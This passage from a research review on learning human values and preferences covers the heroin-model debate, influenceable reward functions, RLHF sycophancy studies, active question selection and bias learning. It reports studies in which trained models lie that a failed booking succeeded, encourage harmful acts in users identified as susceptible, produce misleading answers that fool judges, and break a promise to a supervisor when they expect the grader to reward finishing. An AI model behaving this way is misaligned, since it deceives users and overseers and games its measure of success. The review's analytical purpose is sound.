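Armstrong said he had a different machine in mind, which he described in *Heroin model*. This machine has a single model and treats the person's values as a historical fact that it can't change. It can force heroin on someone or leave them alone. Afterwards the person may seek heroin strongly or mildly, be indifferent, or avoid it mildly or strongly. The possible utility functions include simple ones, such as a mild dislike of heroin, and conditional ones, such as a strong liking for heroin if the machine has forced it on the person and a mild dislike otherwise. Under the response model, people always act rationally on their values.

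The machine starts with probabilities of 0.45 for a strong dislike and 0.45 for a mild one. Forcing heroin on the person is then worth at most −1.15, and leaving them alone is worth at least 1.15, so the machine leaves them alone.

Now suppose that the machine learns how people react before it decides. People who have had heroin forced on them desperately seek more, while others mildly avoid it. If people are always rational, the only utility function that fits both facts is one in which they strongly like heroin after it has been forced on them and mildly dislike it otherwise. Under that function, forcing heroin on a person is worth 2 and leaving the person alone is worth 1, so the machine forces heroin on the person.

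This is the same error as fitting a utility function to the seductive question, and observation can't expose it here either. But this machine acts on the result, and more accurate predictions made its behaviour worse. A better response model would include the fact that heroin makes people seek heroin regardless of what they valued before, so it wouldn't treat their behaviour after an injection as evidence of their values.

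The forum discussion of *Heroin model* identified a weakness in the model's utilities. The person never chooses whether the machine forces heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how being forced compares with being left alone. Subtracting 1,000 from every utility in the forced case would leave all the predictions of their behaviour the same, but the machine would then leave the person alone. The machine's decision therefore depends on an assumption about how the two sets of utilities compare, which comes from its designers or its starting probabilities.

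Armstrong answered that desperately seeking the drug could count as evidence of high utility. His critic asked why it wasn't evidence of very low utility without the drug, and Armstrong conceded the point. Another commenter imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. A rational person would avoid the first dose, but after taking it would desperately seek the second, and would be worse off for having started.

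The critic also disputed that the machine makes preferences easier to satisfy. If addicts demanded twice as much heroin as the machine could supply, their preferences would be harder to satisfy than before, yet a machine that treats strong seeking as a sign of high utility would still inject the addicts.

The example therefore shows that a Bayesian learner with fixed values in its model can do something people would call manipulation, not that it will. The learner can do this even though it has no incentive to change its own conclusion and its learning process is uninfluenceable by its own model.

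### The assumption that decides the dispute

Christiano's argument requires that people's values not depend on what the learner does. If they don't, and the learner's model represents them that way, the learner can't gain by steering its own conclusions. For its behaviour to be good as well, the response model must correctly separate how the learner's actions affect people's answers from how their values do. Armstrong's objection is mostly about this second requirement, and the two men disagreed less than the argument suggests. Armstrong agreed that placing the values before the learner's actions would remove the incentive, but hadn't seen a convincing way to do it. Christiano was sceptical that anyone could build an adequate response model, and said that this difficulty would be a more direct criticism of the approach.

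Several recent designs of the kind Armstrong criticised, now called assistance games, satisfy the assumption of independence by construction. *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws the shared goal at random from a fixed distribution at the start, and the assistant has to infer it. The test environment has about 10^400 possible goals, but the assistant can't change which one was drawn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from one round to the next, but it still satisfies the assumption because the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't influence it.

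The assumption fails for systems that treat a signal as the definition of success. A commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* explains that designers may build such systems anyway because it is easy to point an early system to an input field that its programmers control, and very hard to define "what the programmers really value" as something the system can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm meant to ask a user for a secret password. It gets its reward when the user enters the right password, so it has a reason to tell the user the password.

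Even if a design meets the assumption on paper, the people it learns from may not. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people whose reward functions can change in response to what an AI system does. In their example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at 100. A system that adds up the ratings he holds at each step loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on every later one. Over any period longer than two steps, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have essentially this objective. They also argue that many versions of RLHF have objectives with similar faults,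 which become a practical problem when trained language models learn to manipulate their users.

Freezing Bob's reward function at the start removes the incentive to convert him, but the result then depends on when the system learned that function. If he already believed the theories by then, the system would keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They also find that the mathematics doesn't always determine which influence is bad, because the same numbers can represent either a conversion to conspiracy theories or a change that most people would welcome.

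*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the system's influence on people's preferences directly. The system estimates a person's well-being and tries to increase it, but only through policies that the person's meta-preferences allow. Meta-preferences are preferences about how the system may treat the person's other preferences, including how far it may shift them and whether it may set short-term wants against longer-term values. If the system learns the meta-preferences by asking about them, it can influence those answers too.

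## Language models trained on people's judgements

Language models often agree with users they should correct, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Many researchers blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's approval and can go wrong at three separate points. Raters may reward agreement over accuracy. The reward model may learn a stronger or broader preference for agreement than the raters have. Optimisation may produce replies that score highly without being good. A company that confuses these faults may, for example, hire new raters when the problem is in the reward model.

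### What raters prefer

Sycophancy was easy to find in AI assistants in 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five of them in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27 per cent.

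To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices, all else being equal. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature shifted the raters' choices by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

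Users are often right, so some of that agreement was appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. The Meta researchers used a language model to classify users' claims, for example as valid, contested or invalid, and to score how far each reply endorsed them. The model's ratings of whether the agreement was appropriate matched those of a human majority on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

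They applied it to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, from which Sharma and colleagues took their data, crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, people from five countries choose among four replies. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

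| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid, factual | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

The first two rows mostly show that people like agreement, often for good reason. The clearest sign that raters rewarded the wrong feature is the figure of 23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, though calling a moral claim invalid requires a normative assumption. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to the same kind of claim, so the bias depends on who answers and what they are asked to do. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

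In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will prefer the reply that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena data fit this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

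### What the reward model adds

Shapira and colleagues prove that, if raters follow the standard response model, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons and free to give any reply any score would reproduce the raters' bias without enlarging it. They measure this bias as the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one, which can favour corrections even when agreeing replies win most of the votes. For example, if agreeing replies get 65 per cent of the votes in four-fifths of the pairs and 5 per cent in the rest, they win 53 per cent of all votes. But the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

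Any exaggeration must therefore come from limited data or a limited reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. If most claims in a dataset are valid, raters reward agreement because the claims are valid, but the reward model may learn that agreement is good in itself. They didn't train a reward model to test this.

Sharma and colleagues compared the reward model behind Claude 2 with human raters on 266 common misconceptions. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that endorsed the mistake. The reward model scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Detail probably explains part of this, because the explained correction usually scored higher than the persuasive reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, the persuasive reply scored higher than the explained correction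 45 per cent of the time.

Human raters likewise preferred the explained correction most of the time, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging somebody else's belief and couldn't look anything up, so many of their mistakes probably came from not knowing the answer rather than from wanting agreement. The comparison also favoured the persuasive replies, because the researchers had picked each one as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

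Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for bias on factual questions to which a user had added a false suggestion or an unjustified objection. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Nobody collected human ratings of the same replies, so the result shows that the learned values were wrong on those questions but not whether the raters or the reward model introduced the error. Of the three effects, exaggeration by the reward model has the least direct evidence.

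### What optimisation does to a small bias

With RLHF's usual penalty for moving far from the starting model, training ideally changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and k measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model initially endorses a false belief in 20 per cent of its replies, and each of those replies scores 0.5 more than a correction. Under the standard response model with b = 1, 62 per cent of raters would prefer the endorsement. The model endorses the belief 29 per cent of the time at k = 1, 65 per cent at k = 4, and 97 per cent at k = 10. Training can therefore turn a modest majority among raters into almost invariable behaviour, even when the reward model copies the raters exactly. If corrections had the 0.5 advantage instead, training at k = 4 would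 cut endorsements to 3 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction with best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N sampling made replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But reinforcement learning against the same reward model made the model repeat such mistakes more often and increased its tendency to praise work more when users said they liked it.

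Even a reward model that scores corrections higher on average can select bad replies if a few of them score extremely well. Suppose 90 per cent of replies correct a mistaken user and score 0, 8 per cent agree clumsily and score −1, and 2 per cent agree so smoothly that they score 3. Replies that agree score −0.2 on average, and keeping the better of two replies reduces their share from 10 to 4.6 per cent. But their share rises to 18 per cent when the best of 10 is kept, and to 87 per cent with the best of 100. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for this problem, where raising the score beyond some point makes the results worse.

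### More convincing, but no more correct

People can often spot the results of over-optimisation. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) cite a model that was trained on upvotes from the website Stack Exchange and produced longer and worse replies. They wanted to know whether training could also produce errors that people miss.

They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked code with only a few simple tests. They then paid 35 readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgements.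 Readers had three minutes and could see the passage, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

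Training barely changed the share of correct answers. The judges didn't know which model had produced an answer, never saw a question twice, and spent at least as long on the trained model's work. Most of them got worse at judging answers, including 90 per cent of the programmers. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests. When the researchers rewarded answers for being correct instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often.

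The experiment had a serious flaw. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts) that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The trained model received an extract too short to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. As a result, the reward models could hardly identify correct answers, and the trained model could hardly learn to give them. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

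They then reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study still shows that a policy exploited a flawed measure and that its output fooled real people. But the measure contained almost no information about correctness, so we can infer little about ordinary RLHF from the size of the effect.

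### Ratings from the users themselves

A model usually has little information about the individual raters hired to judge its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves, and their ratings can teach a model which tricks work on which users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged it, so the assistant learned to encourage it.

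The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the second setting reward such encouragement. The assistant learned to identify those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored highest this way because encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98 per cent. The simulated profiles made the susceptible users easy to identify by describing them as gullible or dependent, but the researchers report that the assistant also learned to target them without that hint.

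Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this assistant and the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling. These are clear cases of a model exploiting a flawed measure, since a thumbs-up records the user's satisfaction at that moment, not whether the advice was good. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the study can't show how many real users would do the same.

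### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

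Several checks failed to stop the release. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small user trial that had gone well. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one relied partly on the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training, and it could easily have the same bias. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that it would block a release over such problems even when user trials look good.

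This looks like a policy exploiting a flawed measure, and the successful trial also shows that people like agreement. But the explanation is the company's early assessment and didn't come from an experiment that removed only the new signal.

### How much sycophancy comes from preferences?

Sycophancy can also appear before any preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models whose developers had published a version after each training stage. The table gives the models' sycophancy scores in per cent. "Imitation" is the stage in which a model learns to copy example replies.

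| Test | Model | Before imitation | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
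| Flatters the user when giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Imitation increased flattery and the echoing of opinions much more than preference training did. OLMo 3's largest later increase, from 81.8 to 93.5, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

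This is good evidence that preferences didn't cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because all three models are small and learned directly from fixed sets of comparisons, without a search for replies that score highly with a reward model. Such a search can amplify a small bias. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, a model was more sycophantic after training with such a search than before.

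Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree, because the written criteria the judge applies can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model under criteria that emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9 per cent when they suppressed it. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause trouble, whereas 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

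The same team found a larger effect without further training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often real users get bad answers.

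### Improvements that people would endorse

Some of the same experiments show that learned rewards can improve behaviour. In the corrected reading experiment, a reward model trained on ordinary votes raised accuracy by 23 points. Preference training made two of the three open models more than 5 points less likely to drop a correct answer under pressure. When Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and used Claude 2's reward model to choose among its replies, the chosen replies were more truthful than the model's usual ones. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when a perfect judge chose from the same replies.

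None of these studies had people reconsider their judgements, so accuracy has to serve as a proxy for what they would endorse on reflection. This is reasonable for factual questions, since hardly anyone who asks one wants a wrong answer. Accuracy is also stronger evidence of what people would endorse than the contractors' preference for InstructGPT, which itself recorded immediate approval.

### Following the user or the grader

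A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. If the grader, the process that scores a model's replies, rewards what users want, a model that tries to help users will behave identically to one that tries to get high scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

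They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted without describing how any model behaved. If the two copies then write code differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference they follow. The conflict between the preferences matters because a model that knows only the grader's preference might reasonably assume that users share it.

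The researchers repeated this with two other features of coding style and two other parties, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. When neither party was the grader, the results changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

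A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader would reward honesty. The model followed the measure even when it had information that the measure was flawed. It hadn't necessarily misunderstood what people value, since its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged that leadership wanted honesty before it broke the promise.

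The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs. The grader in their documents also checked code automatically rather than modelling people's preferences, although their definition of a grader includes reward models. Other reports suggest that the tendency isn't unique to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

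## Better questions and better readings of the answers

### Choosing what to ask

Some errors come from badly chosen questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move. At first, the robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would rule out half the range if the answer were reliable, but hardly anyone can tell the two speeds apart, so the answer will be close to random.

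A popular selection rule called volume removal leads to such questions. It looks for the question that should eliminate the most candidate reward functions, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options gets the highest possible score. They recommend a different measure:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the respondent's values

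Suppose again that a respondent prefers either A or B by 2 units, with equal probability, and that b = 1. The learner gives each answer to "A or B?" a 50 per cent chance, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. If the respondent's values were known, the 12 per cent chance of a slip would still leave 0.53 bits, so the information gain is 0.47 bits. A choice between two copies of A also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the respondent's values wouldn't reduce it, so the gain is zero. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

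In simulations and tests with a real robot, people found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer, and the robot learned faster. The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. It should stop once no question would yield enough information to justify the time the respondent needs to answer it.

Choosing questions carefully can greatly reduce the number needed, but the effect depends on the problem. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 random questions to cut its preference errors to 10 per cent. Choosing questions by information gain reduced this to 563, and another rule, Boundary Lookahead, reduced it to 413. As the number of reward features grew, the advantage of information gain shrank until it needed more questions than random selection. Information gain is also difficult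 to calculate for large reward models, because the learner has to sample from the many parameter settings that fit the answers so far. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem. For RLHF, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a way to choose which pairs of replies people should label, with a guarantee on how many labels it needs.

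These methods lose fewer answers to random error, but they calculate a question's value from the learner's response model. If people favor long replies for their length and the model leaves this out, choosing better questions only leads the learner to the wrong ranking sooner.

### Hypothetical cases that separate rival values

Two sets of values can differ in ways that ordinary situations may never reveal. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train from one track to another. If there are people on the current track and the other is empty, a person who wants to minimise deaths and a person who objects to actively causing a death will both divert the train. They disagree only when the other track has at least one person on it, but fewer than the current track.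 Because this may never happen in the situations the learner observes, the paper's method has the learner invent such cases.

Their method, ReQueST, first learns from random exploration how an environment behaves. It then generates imaginary sequences of events, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The method looks for four kinds of sequence:

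- Those on which the networks disagree most.
- Those with the highest predicted reward, so that the user can catch bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good.
- Those with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the networks treat as unsafe.
- Those least like the earlier examples.

In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one, and the trained agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from real behaviour in the training environment fell into it 75 per cent of the time. The researchers designed the task to produce this contrast by starting training far from the trap and testing near it. Their simulated users also never made mistakes. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later applied the method with real people and reported about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour typical of reinforcement learning.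 The paper assumes that people can recognise states that are unsafe or nearly so.

The most informative cases can also be the hardest to judge. ReQueST has a setting that trades informativeness against realism. Unrealistic sequences were essential in the navigation task, but in a car racing game the method worked best when it kept to sequences that could happen. Moral dilemmas add a further difficulty because people rarely have settled views about situations they have never considered. Even if a synthesised case can separate two hypotheses in theory, respondents may form their preferences on the spot.

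### Finding what earlier teaching missed

People who teach a robot can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but barely notice how close it gets to a person. A learner that treats both distances as deliberate will start with the wrong idea of how close the mug should get to people, and waste its early questions correcting it.

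In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot look for such gaps before it asks anything. Their method uses the variation in the demonstrations to identify features that the teacher neglected, and a language model to identify irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then chooses questions by information gain, so it tends to ask about the neglected features, where most of the remaining uncertainty lies. The robot can also tell the respondent which features to focus on.

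In simulations, this starting point improved the reward from the robot's chosen behaviour by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions, compared with standard selection. The largest improvement was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the new starting point and the instructions each improved the result significantly, and they worked better together. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features in that study, and a robot with a wrong list would discard good information.

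The instructions also have a drawback. A respondent who compares two paths only by their distance from a person doesn't reveal how much extra risk to the laptop they would accept to increase that distance. In simulations with one neglected feature, results with instructions improved at first and then declined, because the robot gave that feature more and more weight without learning how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves.

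### An informative question can mislead the respondent

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that puts away dishes. It has already learned that its user wants the dishes stacked, but not how high to carry them. The table compares three questions the robot could ask.

| Question | First option | Second option | What the robot learns about height | What the user is likely to infer |
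|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Carries low, stacks | Carries high, doesn't stack | A lot | The robot doesn't know about stacking |
| Revealing | Starts low, ends high, stacks | Starts high, ends low, stacks | Nothing, because the average height is the same | The robot is unsure only about height |
| Combined | Carries low, stacks | Starts high, then comes down and stacks | A useful amount | The robot is unsure only about height |

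The informative question can also confuse people by setting one preference against another. A user who likes dishes carried high but also wants them stacked has to give up one or the other, and may not know which preference the robot is asking about. Some participants in the researchers' studies were unsure how to answer such questions.

Habibian and colleagues choose a robot's questions by adding to information gain a second score for how well each question would help the user guess what the robot has learned. They assume that people remember the last few questions and think the robot is unsure about features that vary between the options. In an online survey, 50 people saw questions chosen to reveal what the robot had learned, and they correctly identified what it did and didn't know.

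The robot learned about as quickly from the combined questions as from purely informative ones. In a further study, ten people could answer up to 12 questions and stop whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four. People who saw purely informative questions answered all 12, while those who saw combined questions typically stopped after about six. The method gives respondents a better chance of noticing that the robot has misunderstood them and saves them from answering unnecessary questions, but it doesn't correct their answers.

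### Learning biases together with rewards

A designer can also keep the same questions and interpret the answers better. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An AI system that instead assumes the student is biased toward immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

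Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to imitate how people plan. Behaviour alone can't separate values from mistakes, so both versions of their method assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also receives some tasks in which the person's rewards are known, so it can learn the person's biases from those tasks and use them to infer rewards in others. The other also assumes that people are nearly rational, so it starts with a network that plans well and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

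They tested the method on simulated people moving around a grid. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent earned when it acted on the inferred rewards. The average covers 12 types of simulated person.

| Method | Average | Overconfident person | Overconfident person who also makes random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choices, exact planner | 71.9 | 97.5 | 8.7 |
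| Assume optimal choices, neural network | 67.0 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Assume random errors only, neural network | 79.7 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Learn biases from known rewards | 89.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Learn biases from a nearly rational start | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Learn biases without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the biases gave the best averages, but the network's imprecise planning cancelled much of the benefit. For an overconfident person who made no random errors, an exact planner with the wrong assumption did better than either learned model. The last row shows why the extra assumptions matter. With a perfectly rational person, the version without a rational start predicted 72.4 per cent of their actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version with one. But it recovered almost none of the reward, so a designer who judged the two by their predictions would choose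 the wrong version.

A designer can use known rewards in a similar way with preference queries. In the earlier example, people value a short reply 0.5 units more than a long one, but a hidden bonus of 1 for length makes the learner infer −0.5. Suppose the designer also asks people to compare replies with copies padded with empty phrases. If 73 per cent prefer the padded copy, the bonus is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Correcting for it changes the estimate from −0.5 to 0.5. This requires the normative assumption that padding is worthless, and it works only if people overvalue padded replies and other long replies by the same amount.

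A known bias can even help a learner work out what a person prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would avoid a dangerous hole whatever rewards lay beyond it, so a learner could infer nothing about those rewards from the person's behaviour. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. A learner that knows about the optimism can tell which reward the person prefers, but one that assumes the person is rational would misread the choice.

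### Combining answers with other behaviour

People also reveal their values by demonstrating tasks, correcting a robot or switching it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* applies the standard response model to all of these. For each, the designer specifies what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

| What the person does | What they could have done | What their choice stands for |
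|---|---|---|
| Compares two clips | Picked the other clip | The behaviour in the chosen clip |
| Demonstrates a task | Given any other demonstration | The demonstrated behaviour |
| Pushes a robot arm aside | Pushed it in any other way | The robot's path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Done nothing | The robot's behaviour up to then, followed by staying still |
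| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | The behaviour the person had expected |

Suppose a respondent has answered "A", so the learner gives the pro-A hypothesis a probability of 0.88. The learner starts to carry out A, and the respondent switches it off. If continuing is worth 1 unit more than stopping under the pro-A hypothesis and 1 unit less under the pro-B hypothesis, the probability of being switched off is 0.27 under pro-A and 0.73 under pro-B. The interruption therefore lowers the learner's probability for the pro-A hypothesis to 0.73, so the learner still favors it, but less strongly.

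In simulated grid tasks, demonstrations taught the learner most at the beginning, while comparisons were better for refining its estimate later. Using both led to better behaviour than demonstrations alone and took fewer queries than comparisons alone. These simulations treated every demonstration and comparison as correct, so they don't show whether one kind of evidence can expose systematic errors in the other.

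How much a second piece of evidence adds to an answer depends on whether their errors are separate. The usual calculation treats each piece of evidence as independent given the person's values. Under that assumption, if the answer "A" raises the probability of the pro-A hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.88, a second, equally strong signal raises it to 0.98. But both signals may come from the same false belief. For example, a person who wrongly thinks a shortcut is safe may both demonstrate it and prefer it in a comparison. The second signal then adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 0.88.

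Combining evidence also can't reconcile responses that express different preferences, such as the choices and prices in the gambling experiments. Each new kind of behaviour requires another assumption about the alternatives the person considered. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* warns that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

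### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

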